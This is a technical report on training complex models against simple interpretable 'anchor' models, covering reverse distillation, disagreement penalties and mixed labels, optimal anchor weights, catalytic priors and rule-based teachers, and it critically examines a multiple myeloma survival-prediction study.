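# Training a complex model against a simple interpretable one: methods of transfer and the inheritance of errors

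## Simple models as teachers of complex ones

A simple model that people can interpret can guide the training of a larger model that is too complex to interpret. *Interpretable Multiple Myeloma Prognosis with Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Data* (Rachidi, Bozorgpanah and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that estimates whether a patient with multiple myeloma, a cancer of plasma cells, will die within five years of diagnosis. The network has 18 inputs. A logistic regression with only two inputs, the patient's age and blood level of the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase, guided its training. The training penalised the network for departing from the regression's estimates as well as for errors on the patients' actual outcomes.

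The small model in such an arrangement is the *anchor*. It is one kind of *teacher*, a model whose outputs serve as training targets for another model, the *student*. In most of the literature the teacher is large and the student small. Here the sizes are reversed, and because an anchor is crude by design, the student may learn some of the anchor's mistakes along with whatever the anchor gets right.

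### What makes a model readable

A logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a sum s, and converts s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A model with two inputs has three numbers to inspect. A rule list can be short enough to state in one sentence. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes a complete one that predicts re-arrest within two years for males aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences, and predicts no arrest for everyone else. Scoring systems, common in medicine, use whole-number points. One of Rudin's examples adds or subtracts a point for each of five facts about age and past arrests. A total of 1 means a 50.0% risk, and a total of 2 means a 73.1% risk.

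Researchers call such models *intrinsically interpretable*, because the model is its own explanation. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with post-hoc methods, which approximate a complex model after training and may misdescribe how it reached a decision.

"Interpretable" can mean several things, and a simple model may not satisfy all of them. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates *simulatability* (a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time) from *decomposability* (each input and weight has a plain meaning). A linear model with thousands of inputs is not simulatable and may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Weights can also mislead. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also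 includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Zhang, Karakasidis and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization*, point out that the same linear model may be clear to someone with statistical training and opaque to someone without it.

Kodialam, Boiarsky and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Contextual Clinical Prediction with Reverse Distillation*, trained a deep network for health-insurance records on the outputs of logistic regressions. Their regression for predicting death kept 106 inputs with non-zero weights. The one for predicting surgery kept 2,000, so a doctor could hardly hold it in mind, even though it is linear.

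### Losses, soft labels and two kinds of fault

Supervised training uses examples with known answers to search for a model with a small average error, or *loss*. Zhang and colleagues write out the standard extended form, in which training minimises the average loss plus a multiple of some penalty on the model. When the penalty measures disagreement with an anchor, this report calls the multiplier the *anchor weight*, α. At α = 0 the student learns only from the true labels, and as α grows the anchor has more influence.

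The usual loss for probabilities is *cross-entropy*, −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)], where y is the label and p is the model's probability. For a patient who died (y = 1), the loss is 0.36 if the model predicts 0.7 and 2.30 if it predicts 0.1.

A *soft label* is a target given as a probability, say 0.7, where an ordinary label would be 1. Cross-entropy accepts y = 0.7 without any change, but its minimum is then above zero: a student that outputs exactly 0.7 still incurs 0.61. Subtracting this floor leaves the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures only the disagreement between an anchor's probability g and a student's probability h:

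KL(g‖h) = g ln(g/h) + (1 − g) ln((1 − g)/(1 − h))

When the anchor gives a probability of 0.7, the divergence is 0 if the student also gives 0.7, 0.02 if it gives 0.6 and 0.15 if it gives 0.9. The cross-entropy exceeds the divergence by an amount that depends only on the anchor, so minimising either one leads to the same student.

An anchor's probabilities can be wrong because the anchor is miscalibrated or because it is misspecified, and the two problems are easy to confuse. A model is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70 of every 100 patients given a 70% risk of death die. A model is *misspecified* if it cannot express the true relation, in which case more data does not remove the error. Suppose equal numbers of patients have low, middling and high levels of a substance in the blood, and their risks of death are 40%, 10% and 40%. In a logistic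 regression with a single weight on that level, the predicted risk can only rise or only fall as the level increases, and the best fit to evenly spaced levels is a flat 30% for everybody. This prediction is perfectly calibrated, since 30% of the patients do die, but it is 10 points too low for patients with low or high levels and 20 points too high for those with middling levels.

The same example shows how a student's *mimicry error* (its average distance from its teacher's outputs) can differ from its *true error* (its average distance from the correct answer). A student that copies the flat 30% exactly has a mimicry error of zero and a true error of about 13 percentage points.

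### Ordinary distillation and its reversal

Models are usually trained in the other direction, with a complex model teaching a simple one. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) named this *knowledge distillation*, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. The purpose was to reduce the compute needed for deployment. A large network, or a group of them, learns the task first, and its output probabilities become soft labels for training a small network. Hinton and colleagues argued that even the probabilities of wrong answers carry information. For example, a picture of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot.

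Such probabilities are often too tiny to affect training, and *temperature* is the remedy. A network computes a raw score z for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

The temperature T is normally 1. Scores of 5, 2 and 0 then give probabilities of about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01; at T = 5 the same scores give 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19. The teacher and student use the same high temperature during training, and the student returns to T = 1 afterwards. Where true labels exist, Hinton and colleagues add a second loss term for them, computed at T = 1 and usually given a much lower weight. They also multiply the soft-label loss by T², because its gradients scale as 1/T² and raising T would otherwise change the balance between the two terms.

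"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports that a large network made 67 test errors on handwritten digits. A smaller network made 146 when trained on ordinary labels, and 74 when it also matched the large network's soft labels. In a further experiment, the student's training data contained no 3s, yet it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after an adjustment to a single bias term, which was tuned on that test set. The teacher's soft labels for other digits had given the student enough information to recognise a digit missing from its training data. The same mechanism can also transfer the teacher's errors.

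In a speech experiment by the same group, a network trained on 3% of the training set reached 44.5% accuracy with ordinary labels and 57.0% with soft ones, close to the 58.9% reached with the full set. But the teacher that produced the soft labels had trained on the full set, so they included information from the missing 97%. An anchor fitted to the same few cases as its student can't supply information from other cases, though it can add a restrictive form or knowledge from outside the data.

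Later researchers used distillation to make models easier to interpret, but they still transferred knowledge from large models to small ones. *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (Liu, Wang and Matwin, 2018) distilled an image network into a decision tree that was about 1% to 5% more accurate than ordinary trees of the same depth. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (Biehler, Guermazi and Starck, 2022) did similar work for a French bank, where regulation favours simple models. This direction remains the norm. In *Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026), for example, a complex teacher guides a separate linear student around each case to be predicted.

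Kodialam and colleagues call training a complex model to match a simple one *reverse distillation*. Hinton and colleagues' small student typically could not match its large teacher exactly, but a large network often can match a logistic regression. Kodialam and colleagues proved that, in the limit of very wide layers, their network can reproduce the regressions they used. A perfect copy would be pointless, though, since the simple model already exists. Any gain in accuracy has to come from the student's departures from the simple model, and the student must learn where to depart mainly from the true labels.

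Soft labels also carry less information when the outcome is yes-or-no. Biehler and colleagues list three benefits that earlier work ascribes to soft labels: they discourage overfitting, shift weight towards typical examples, and convey which classes resemble each other. The last benefit disappears when there is only one wrong answer. The loss functions of Kodialam and colleagues and of Rachidi and colleagues, both for yes-or-no outcomes, contain no temperature.

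### What an anchor is for

People attach anchors for different reasons, and each reason needs its own evidence. The easiest to test is accuracy when data are scarce. In *Physics-Guided Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery*, Jia, Willard and colleagues (2020) predicted water temperature in Lake Mendota, Wisconsin. Their teacher was an *uncalibrated simulator*, a physical lake model run with default parameters rather than ones fitted to the site. Its parts represent known processes such as evaporation and mixing, though it is not a small model. With 16 temperature observations, their network had a root-mean-square error of 4.11 °C when trained from scratch and 2.06 °C when first trained on the simulator's output. The simulator's own error was 2.95 °C, or 2.62 °C after fitting to the same amount of data. With all the observations, the two networks' errors were 1.47 and 1.38 °C, respectively.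 Claims about accuracy with scarce data need comparisons at several training-set sizes, because the advantage may be large at one size and slight at another.

A second reason is to make the complex model behave as domain knowledge requires, which high test accuracy can fail to show. Lipton recounts a model of death from pneumonia, described by Caruana and colleagues, that gave patients with asthma a *lower* risk. The records showed that pattern because hospitals had treated these patients more aggressively, and using the model for triage would have withdrawn the treatment that lowered their risk. Test data from the same hospitals contain the same pattern, so they would not expose the problem. A regression fitted to the same records, with asthma among its inputs, could learn the same wrong sign, but a person can see the weight and correct it before the regression is used as an anchor. Checking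 whether the complex model behaves as required means measuring that behaviour directly. Jia and colleagues, for instance, measured how far predicted temperatures violated conservation of energy. Penalising violations reduced them, though the researchers warn that strict compliance with their simplified energy formula could harm accuracy.

Another hope is that people will find the complex model easier to check. Zhang and colleagues define a model's explainability for a particular user by how little uncertainty remains about its output, given that user's own view of the case. By that definition, low divergence from an anchor is little evidence of explainability unless the user can also predict the anchor. Studies with users would provide better evidence, for example by testing whether clinicians can predict the model's output or notice when it is wrong. Intuition is a poor substitute for such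 studies because, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) notes, experiments with people have sometimes given unexpected results.

### Why not deploy the simple model?

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, challenges the whole approach by arguing that a readable model should be used in place of the complex one if it is as accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that a model must give up accuracy to be interpretable, especially when the data are tables of meaningful features. In a project on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the models and correcting the data led to significant improvements. The three-rule list above is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool with more than 130 factors, on data from Broward County, Florida. Rudin therefore suggests a mandate that would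 prohibit black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the task.

Other evidence partly supports this. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which opaque ensembles were more accurate than readable models, but by a limited margin. In the myeloma study, the two-input regression classified 85 of 122 test patients correctly, and the network without an anchor classified 84 correctly.

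Anchoring is meant for cases where the complex model captures something the simple one cannot. Kodialam and colleagues give the clearest example. They scored each model by the probability that it ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not. Their regressions scored 83.4% for death, 79.2% for surgery and 73.1% for hospitalisation, and the network anchored by reverse distillation scored 85.6%, 83.1% and 74.3%. Without the anchor, the same network scored 72.7% for hospitalisation, so it beat the regression on that outcome only with the anchor. In one illustrative case, the regression gave a woman aged 90 or over a 5.4% risk of death and the network gave her 71.1%; she died. The network's attention weights linked a heart attack in 2016 to a cluster of visits for vascular disease in 2011, a connection that the regression's fixed time windows could not capture.

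This answers Rudin only in part. Kodialam and colleagues tried one family of readable models, and the benchmark by Billa and colleagues suggests that one family is too few. It found no stable ranking among seven interpretable methods across 79 classification datasets, so a logistic regression may lose to a complex model where an optimised tree or a more flexible additive model would have done about as well. Anyone who wants to justify an anchored model on accuracy should compare it with several readable models, including the anchor, and with the same complex model trained alone.

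### Ways of attaching an anchor

Training can include a *penalty* for disagreeing with the anchor, as in the myeloma study, where disagreement adds to the loss at every step. In *pretraining*, the student first learns to reproduce the anchor's outputs and then trains on the true labels, so later training can overwrite what it learned from the anchor. An *additive correction* keeps the anchor inside the finished model. In *Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data*, Holvoet, Antonio and Henckaerts (2023) start from the prediction of a generalized linear model, the insurance industry's standard tool, and use a neural network to adjust it. The last method gives the teacher *privileged information*, meaning inputs available during training but not when the model is in use, such as a laboratory result that arrives after the decision. In generalized distillation, the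 student learns to predict that teacher's soft labels from the ordinary inputs alone.

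## Penalising disagreement with the simple model

When the anchor acts through a penalty, as in the myeloma study of Rachidi and colleagues, training searches for the student h that minimises the average over the training cases of

L(h(x), y) + α · KL(g(x)‖h(x))

Here L is the cross-entropy on the true label y, g(x) is the anchor's probability for a patient with inputs x, and α is the anchor weight. The penalty is based on explainable empirical risk minimization, the framework of Zhang and colleagues. The researchers fit the anchor first and hold it fixed while they train the student. After training, the student makes predictions without the anchor.

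The student turns a raw score s into a probability h. The slope of this loss with respect to s is (h − y) + α(h − g), where the first term moves h towards the label y and the second moves it towards the anchor's prediction g. Suppose a patient died (y = 1), the anchor predicts g = 0.6 and the student currently predicts h = 0.8. The label's term is −0.2 and the anchor's is +0.2α. At α = 1 the terms cancel and the student's prediction stays at 0.8. At α = 8 the anchor's term is +1.6, so the prediction moves down towards 0.6.

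### One mixed label

The two terms collapse into one. Cross-entropy is linear in its target, and the cross-entropy between g and h can stand in for KL(g‖h) without changing the resulting student. Writing CE(t, h) for the cross-entropy with target t,

CE(y, h) + α · CE(g, h) = (1 + α) · CE(ỹ, h), where ỹ = (y + αg)/(1 + α)

Training with the penalty is therefore the same as ordinary training on the mixed label ỹ. With an anchor at 0.6 and α = 1, a patient who died gets the label 0.80 and a patient who survived gets 0.30. At α = 8 the labels are 0.64 and 0.53, so the true outcome shifts the label by only 1/(1 + α), or 0.11.

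Now take many patients with the same inputs and a true probability of death η. Their true labels average η, so their mixed labels average (η + αg)/(1 + α). A student that can output any probability for any inputs, trained on unlimited data, converges to exactly that value. If η = 0.3 and g = 0.6, it settles at 0.45 when α = 1 and at 0.57 when α = 8. Its remaining error is

h − η = [α/(1 + α)] · (g − η)

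which is half the anchor's error at α = 1 and eight ninths of it at α = 8. More data cannot remove this error while α stays fixed, because every new case arrives with the same admixture of g. A less flexible student aims at the same blend and gets as near as its form allows.

The identity assumes that the penalty and the true labels cover the same cases. But the penalty needs only the anchor's output, so researchers can also compute it on unlabelled cases. In a region with unlabelled cases and no labelled ones, the student's only target is g, and there are no true labels there to correct the anchor's errors.

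Some researchers write the loss as (1 − w)·L + w·KL, with w between 0 and 1. This loss gives the same student when w = α/(1 + α), so α = 1 corresponds to w = 0.5 and α = 8 to w = 0.89. The conversion matters when comparing studies, because a weight of 1 means an equal blend in the α notation but no true labels in the w notation.

### How much weight to give the anchor

If the penalty always leaves a residue of the anchor's error, why use it? The answer is noise. Take n cases with identical inputs and true probability η. A student trained on their labels alone predicts their observed frequency, which is right on average but varies between samples with variance v = η(1 − η)/n. The penalty replaces that frequency with a blend of the frequency and g. If d = g − η is the anchor's error, the student's expected squared error is

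(v + α²d²)/(1 + α)²

Raising α dilutes the noise v and lets in more of the anchor's error d. Setting the derivative to zero gives αd² = v, so the best weight is

α* = v/d² = variance / (anchor error)²

Let η = 0.3 and g = 0.4, so that d² = 0.01. With 21 cases, v is also 0.01 and the best weight is α = 1. The penalty then halves the squared error, from 0.010 to 0.005. With 210 cases, v is 0.001 and the best weight falls to 0.1, which lowers the error only from 0.001 to 0.0009. Keeping α = 1 would nearly triple the error to 0.00275, and any weight above 0.22 gives a larger error than no penalty. At α = 8, the extra 189 cases lower the error only from 0.0080 to 0.0079.

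The product α*n equals η(1 − η)/d², which does not depend on n. In this example it is 21, so the anchor counts as much as 21 cases. The anchor weight should therefore shrink in inverse proportion to n, and a weight tuned on a small dataset is too high for a larger one.

Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, found the same trade-off in a related problem, supplementing a small dataset with more easily obtained data from another source. For estimating a mean, their best-weighted mixture always has a lower expected error than the real data alone, however far off the surrogate data are. They connect this with Stein's paradox, the classical result that shrinking an estimate of several means towards an arbitrary point reduces the total error if the amount of shrinkage is right. Likewise, α* in the formula above is positive for any finite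 d. But a bad anchor gets very little weight and brings very little gain, and the right weight depends on d, which is unknown in advance. In practice people estimate the weight from held-out data, as Jain and colleagues did in their experiments.

Their formula also contains a term for noise in the surrogate data. An anchor fitted to few cases is also noisy, and if those cases are separate from the student's, the variance of this noise adds to d². If the anchor and the student learn from the same cases, their errors are correlated and the formula does not hold without modification.

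A single α also applies to every kind of case. Suppose two groups have 21 cases each and η = 0.3 in both, and the anchor gives 0.3 for the first group and 0.5 for the second. Without the penalty, the squared error is 0.010 in each group. At α = 1 it falls to 0.0025 in the first and rises to 0.0125 in the second. The average improves, so the penalty would look better on a single overall score, although it has made predictions worse for half the cases. The average error is lowest at α = 0.5, where the error is below 0.010 in both groups.

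Real networks share what they learn between cases with different inputs, so nobody can read v off a formula. The direction of the prediction can still be tested. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, used the mixed loss to train language models, trying weights w of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 with each teacher. One set of comparisons had a student with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens (fragments of words), and teachers of the same size that had seen between 10 and 300 billion tokens. For predicting held-out text from the training source, the best weight rose steadily with the teacher's training:

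| Teacher's training tokens (billions) | Best w | Equivalent α | Change in student's prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.25 | −1.4% |
| 30 | 0.2 | 0.25 | +0.5% |
| 50 | 0.4 | 0.67 | +1.0% |
| 80 | 0.4 | 0.67 | +2.0% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.0 | +2.3% |
| 300 | 0.6 | 1.5 | +3.3% |

The worst teacher harmed the student even at w = 0.2, the lowest weight tried, but the derivation suggests that a smaller weight would at least have done no harm.

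### The myeloma study

Rachidi and colleagues had records of 812 patients at Helsinki University Hospital, 417 of whom died within five years of diagnosis. The 18 inputs were age, 16 blood measurements and the percentage of plasma cells in the bone marrow. The measurements were taken within 30 days of diagnosis, and the researchers filled in missing values with the average from the training data.

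The researchers divided the patients at random into three groups. They used 122 patients only to fit the anchor, 568 to tune and train the network and to choose the anchor's two inputs, and the remaining 122 as the test set. To choose the inputs, they tried every pair of candidates (153 pairs, if all 18 inputs were candidates) and kept the pair with the lowest validation loss, which was age and lactate dehydrogenase (LDH). The abstract calls these features "manually chosen", but the method section describes this exhaustive search.

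Fitting the anchor on separate patients keeps its noise independent of the network's. It also complicates the comparison, because the anchored network draws indirectly on 690 patients and the unanchored one on 568. The baselines do not include an unanchored network trained on all 690, so even a clear gain from the penalty could have come partly from the additional patients.

The study tested a second penalty, based on the Revised International Staging System, which sorts myeloma patients into three risk stages. The full system also uses chromosome abnormalities, which the dataset lacked, so the researchers adapted the rules to use only blood tests. Stage 1 requires low beta-2 microglobulin (a protein in the blood), sufficient albumin and LDH that is not high. Stage 3 requires high beta-2 microglobulin and high LDH, and everyone else is in stage 2. The penalty is the squared distance between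 the network's prediction for a patient and the observed death rate in that patient's stage, averaged within each stage and summed over the three. The death rates were 16.2% in stage 1, 54.6% in stage 2 and 69.8% in stage 3. These three rates are a coarse guide, since 595 of the 812 patients are in stage 2.

The researchers chose the network's architecture and training settings at α = 0, then trained it with each penalty at whole-number values of α from 1 to 8. They report accuracy and AUC, the same ranking score that Kodialam and colleagues used:

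| Model | Accuracy on the 568 | Test accuracy | Correct out of 122 | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-input regression | 0.646 | 0.697 | 85 | 0.696 |
| Network, α = 0 | 0.736 | 0.689 | 84 | 0.686 |
| Network trained on the stage penalty alone | 0.634 | 0.631 | 77 | 0.621 |

When the network was penalised for disagreeing with the regression, its accuracy stayed close to the unpenalised network's and was sometimes slightly higher. With the stage penalty, accuracy mostly fell as α rose. The study's highest reported accuracy for a penalised network is 0.721, or 88 of 122 patients. The AUCs are all within about 0.01 of the accuracies, as one would expect if the researchers had computed them from yes-or-no predictions instead of probabilities. If so, the AUCs add little to the accuracies.

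The best penalised network was right on only four more patients than the unpenalised one. An accuracy of 0.689 on 122 patients has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.61 to 0.77. Comparing two models on the same patients is more sensitive, because only the patients on whom exactly one model is right count towards the difference. But even in the most favourable case, where the better network was right on four such patients and the other on none, a split that lopsided would arise by chance one time in eight. *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* reports the scatter in real data, where a classifier with a mean accuracy of 61% scored anywhere from 51% to 79% on test sets of 100 people.

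The regression's scores show the same scatter, at 0.646 on the 568 patients and 0.697 on the 122. The researchers did not fit its weights on either group, so the larger group gives the steadier estimate, though that estimate is slightly optimistic because the group was also used to choose the inputs. The regression's narrow lead over the network on the test set may be due to chance.

The study also compared the values of α on the test set. The best of eight noisy scores tends to be higher than the score the same model would get on new patients, so 0.721 is probably too high. An unbiased estimate would require choosing α on the 568 patients and then using the test set once.

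The cross-entropy on the test patients is more informative than the accuracies because it takes the predicted probabilities into account. It rose gradually as α increased, with the largest change between α = 0 and α = 1. The mixed label explains this shape, since going from 0 to 1 moves the training target halfway to the anchor, and going from 1 to 8 moves it only another 39% of the way. The rise suggests that every weight tested was too high to improve the probabilities. If the researchers averaged the penalty over the 568 training patients, α = 1 gave the regression as much weight as 568 real patients, and α = 8 as much as 4,544. The experiment did not test weights between 0 and 1, where the best-weight formula would place the optimum for a crude anchor and several hundred cases.

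The penalty did change which inputs the network relied on. The researchers measured this with SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the inputs. An input's share is its average effect on the output as inputs enter the calculation one at a time, over all possible orders. Averaging the size of these shares over the test patients gives a ranking:

| α | Anchor's share of the mixed label | Top three inputs with the regression penalty | Rank of LDH, albumin, beta-2 microglobulin and age with the stage penalty |
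|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | lambda light chains, age, LDH | 3, 5, 8, 2 |
| 1 | 50% | age, LDH, kappa light chains | 1, 2, 5, 3 |
| 2 | 67% | age, LDH, albumin | 1, 2, 3, 7 |
| 3 | 75% | age, LDH, haemoglobin | 1, 2, 3, 7 |
| 4 | 80% | age, LDH, haemoglobin | 1, 2, 3, 11 |
| 5 | 83% | age, LDH, kappa light chains | 1, 2, 3, 11 |
| 6 | 86% | age, LDH, haemoglobin | 1, 2, 4, 12 |
| 7 | 88% | age, LDH, kappa light chains | 1, 2, 3, 11 |
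| 8 | 89% | age, LDH, kappa light chains | 1, 2, 3, 9 |

Age and LDH ranked second and third without a penalty, and took the first two places once disagreement with the regression was penalised at all. A network trained to imitate a function of two inputs should depend on those inputs, so the result confirms that the penalty mechanism works. The lambda free light chains (fragments of antibodies) dropped from first place to below third. The rankings don't show whether the network lost a real signal or stopped fitting noise.

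The stage penalty is more troubling. The staging table uses age only to shift the threshold for high LDH, and the penalty made the network rely less on age too. As α rose, age fell from second place to as low as twelfth, even though the search for the best pair of inputs had selected it. Rachidi and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to reduced sensitivity to differences within stages, and age is one such difference.

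### Averaging the predictions

The blend (η + αg)/(1 + α) can also be applied directly to the outputs of two models. Wu, Keoliya and colleagues (2024), in *DISCRET*, did this for treatment effects, meaning the difference between a person's outcome with and without a treatment. Their readable model, also called DISCRET, writes a short rule for each case, such as "birth weight at most 1.5 and mother aged at most 19", finds the past cases that satisfy it, and subtracts the average outcome of the untreated from that of the treated. The complex model is TransTEE, a transformer network. If ŷ is the readable model's predicted outcome and ŷ′ the network's, the combined prediction is

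(ŷ′ + λŷ)/(1 + λ)

with λ in the role of α. The researchers tried λ = 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10. They trained the combination as a whole and added a separate loss to keep the network's own prediction accurate.

Unlike the penalty, this average keeps the readable model in use after training, so that model's mistakes directly affect every prediction. But it also lets anyone see how much of a prediction came from the rule. The two models share an encoder, the part of the network that turns inputs into internal features, so DISCRET is less independent of the complex model than a regression fitted beforehand would be.

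On cancer data from the TCGA collection, the error in the average treatment effect on new cases was 0.067 for the network, 0.098 for the rules and 0.055 for the combination. On the IHDP data about premature infants, the errors were 0.138, 0.150 and 0.120. The combination beat both of its parts, which can happen when their errors partly cancel. Averaging the network with a second neural network instead gave errors of 0.094 and 0.300, worse than the network alone, so averaging alone does not explain the gain. Wu and colleagues suggest that the rules make the network rely on fewer features and so reduce its variance. The infant data fit that explanation, since the combination improved on the network only for new cases and not for the training cases (0.082 against 0.081). However, the improvements are about as large as the reported uncertainties. On the text and satellite-image datasets, the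 combination's errors were identical to those of the rules alone.

### Synthetic data from the simple model

Statisticians reached nearly the same objective from another direction. In Bayesian statistics, a *prior distribution* expresses what is plausible before the data arrive, and choosing one for a model with many coefficients is hard. Huang, Stein and colleagues (2020), in *Catalytic prior distributions with application to generalized linear models*, let a simpler model supply it. The procedure has four steps:

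1. Fit the simple model to the real data.
2. Generate M artificial cases, for example by drawing each input independently from its observed values, and use the simple model to generate their outcomes.
3. Give each artificial case a weight of τ/M, so that together they count as τ real cases.
4. Fit the complex model to the real and artificial cases combined.

The name "catalytic prior" comes from chemistry, where a small amount of a catalyst enables a reaction. *Bayesian inference on Cox regression models using catalytic prior distributions* (2023) points out that, as M grows, the artificial cases become equivalent to a penalty on the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the simple model. With n real cases, τ corresponds to αn, so fixing τ makes α shrink as data accumulate, as the best-weight formula requires. One default is to set τ to the number of coefficients in the complex model.

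Drawing inputs independently can produce artificial cases with combinations that no patient has, and on those cases the complex model learns only from the simple one. Huang and colleagues accept this because resampling whole patients may leave some coefficients undetermined. They suggest resampling closely related inputs together.

The method grew out of a problem with the United States census. Between 1970 and 1980 the Census Bureau changed its codes for industries and occupations, and one old code could correspond to as many as 60 new ones. Statisticians used logistic regressions to predict the new codes from characteristics such as age and sex, but for some old codes they had fewer than ten examples. With so few examples, the inputs often separate the outcomes perfectly, which makes the best-fitting weights infinite. The statisticians therefore added artificial cases whose probability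 of a positive outcome was the overall proportion of positives. This was enough to keep the weights finite, even though that probability did not depend on the inputs.

Huang and colleagues tested that kind of anchor in simulations with 30 cases and 17 coefficients. Because they had generated the data, they knew the true probabilities and could measure the true error as a divergence from them. The table shows the results when half the inputs affected the outcome. "Noise" is the error rate of a classifier that uses the true probabilities.

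| Noise | Ordinary fit | With the catalytic prior | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.048 | 1.661 | 19% |
| 20% | 1.107 | 0.648 | 41% |
| 30% | 0.748 | 0.287 | 62% |

These results use a τ estimated from the data, which gave the lowest error in all nine simulation settings. The pattern across rows fits the best-weight formula. When outcomes are noisy, the true probabilities lie closer to 0.5, so a constant prediction is roughly right. When noise is low, they lie near 0 or 1, and the same anchor is badly misspecified. The anchor still helped in that case, but less, and it made the complex model overconfident. Its 95% intervals contained the true coefficients about 90% of the time.

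In linear regression, omitting an input from the simple model pulls that input's coefficient in the full model towards zero. In *Catalytic Priors*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022) use a regression on a chosen subset of the inputs as the simple model. The prior for the full model is then a normal distribution centred, apart from sampling noise, on the simple model's coefficients, with zero for every omitted input. A simple model without age is therefore treated as evidence that age has no effect, even if its makers left age out only for simplicity. Something similar happened with the neural network in the myeloma study, where age became less important under the stage penalty.

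### Teachers rebuilt from the student

A fixed anchor requires a complete, fitted simple model, but an earlier method needed only a rule. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016), in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, trained a network to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and added the rule that in a sentence of the form "A but B", the sentiment of B usually prevails. Because the rule cannot classify anything by itself, they combined it with the student's current predictions to make a teacher, which they rebuilt at every training step.

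If p is the student's probability for a label and r, between 0 and 1, measures how well the label satisfies the rule, the teacher's probability q is proportional to

p · exp(−C(1 − r))

with C = 6 in the experiments. Suppose the student gives a whole sentence a 0.4 chance of being positive but gives the clause after "but" a 0.9 chance. In the formula of Hu and colleagues, r is then 0.95 for "positive" and 0.55 for "negative", and the teacher's probability of "positive" comes out at 0.88. The student trains on a mixture of this soft label and the true label. Early in training the teacher is poor because the student is, so the weight w on the teacher starts at zero and grows.

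Errors arise differently in this design because the teacher applies the rule to the student's reading of clause B. If the student misreads the clause, the teacher confidently extends the misreading to the whole sentence, and the student is trained on it as a target.

In the original experiments, accuracy on a standard set of film-review sentences rose from 87.2% to 88.8% for the student, and to 89.3% when the rule was also applied to the finished student's predictions. These figures did not hold up well. Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, reran the published code with 100 random starting points for each version:

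| Version | Average accuracy, all sentences | Average accuracy, "A but B" sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 87.66% | 80.25% |
| Trained with the rule-based teacher | 87.97% | 82.17% |
| Rule applied only to the finished network | 88.73% | 89.56% |
| Both | 88.77% | 89.13% |

Almost all of the benefit came from applying the rule at prediction time. Training on the teacher's soft labels transferred only a small part of it, even on the sentences the rule covered. In a related setup, the plain network's accuracy varied from 83.47% to 87.20% with the random start alone, a spread more than twice the gain first reported for the student. The myeloma study, with its smaller test set, gives one result per value of α and no error bars.

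Later systems kept the idea of a teacher derived from the student. In *LogicMP* (2023), a layer of logical inference revises a network's predictions, and the revised predictions become the network's targets. But Krishna and colleagues also got a larger improvement without using a rule. They replaced the network's word representations with ELMo, which had learned from a large body of text to represent each word according to its context. In a comparison using only whole-sentence labels, this raised accuracy on "A but B" sentences from 78.69% to 86.51%, while the rule-based teacher raised it to 79.04%.

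## Pretraining on the simple model's predictions

Pretraining uses the anchor only in a first stage, whereas a penalty keeps it in the loss until the last training step. The student trains on the anchor's predictions until it roughly reproduces them. A second stage, *fine-tuning*, then continues from those weights on the true labels alone.

The first stage needs no true labels, so it can cover far more cases than the second. Researchers can run the simple model on unlabelled records, on invented inputs or, if it is a scientific model, on conditions nobody has observed.

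Starting a network from existing knowledge is an older idea than distillation. In 1994, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik described *knowledge-based artificial neural networks*, which begin with if-then rules written by experts, such as rules for recognising functional sequences in DNA. They translated each rule into units of a network, with weights that made a unit switch on when the rule's conditions held. They then added weak connections for inputs that the rules ignored and trained the network on labelled examples, so that training could revise the rules. Pretraining reaches a similar starting point without the translation, so it works with any anchor that produces predictions.

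### Why fine-tuning can erase the anchor's errors

Take many patients with the same inputs and a true probability of death of 0.3, and an anchor that gives them 0.6. Under a fixed penalty with α = 1, the student settles at 0.45, because the penalty amounts to training on a mixed label. A pretrained student starts at 0.6 instead. Suppose that each fine-tuning step closes a fraction ε of the gap between its prediction and the observed death rate, which is close to the true probability η when there are many patients. After t steps,

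h − η = (1 − ε)^t · (g − η)

With ε = 0.1, the prediction is 0.40 after 10 steps and 0.30 after 50. The factor (1 − ε)^t shrinks towards zero as training continues, while the corresponding factor for the penalty, α/(1 + α), stays the same. Stopping the fine-tuning early leaves some of the anchor's error in place, much as a small anchor weight would.

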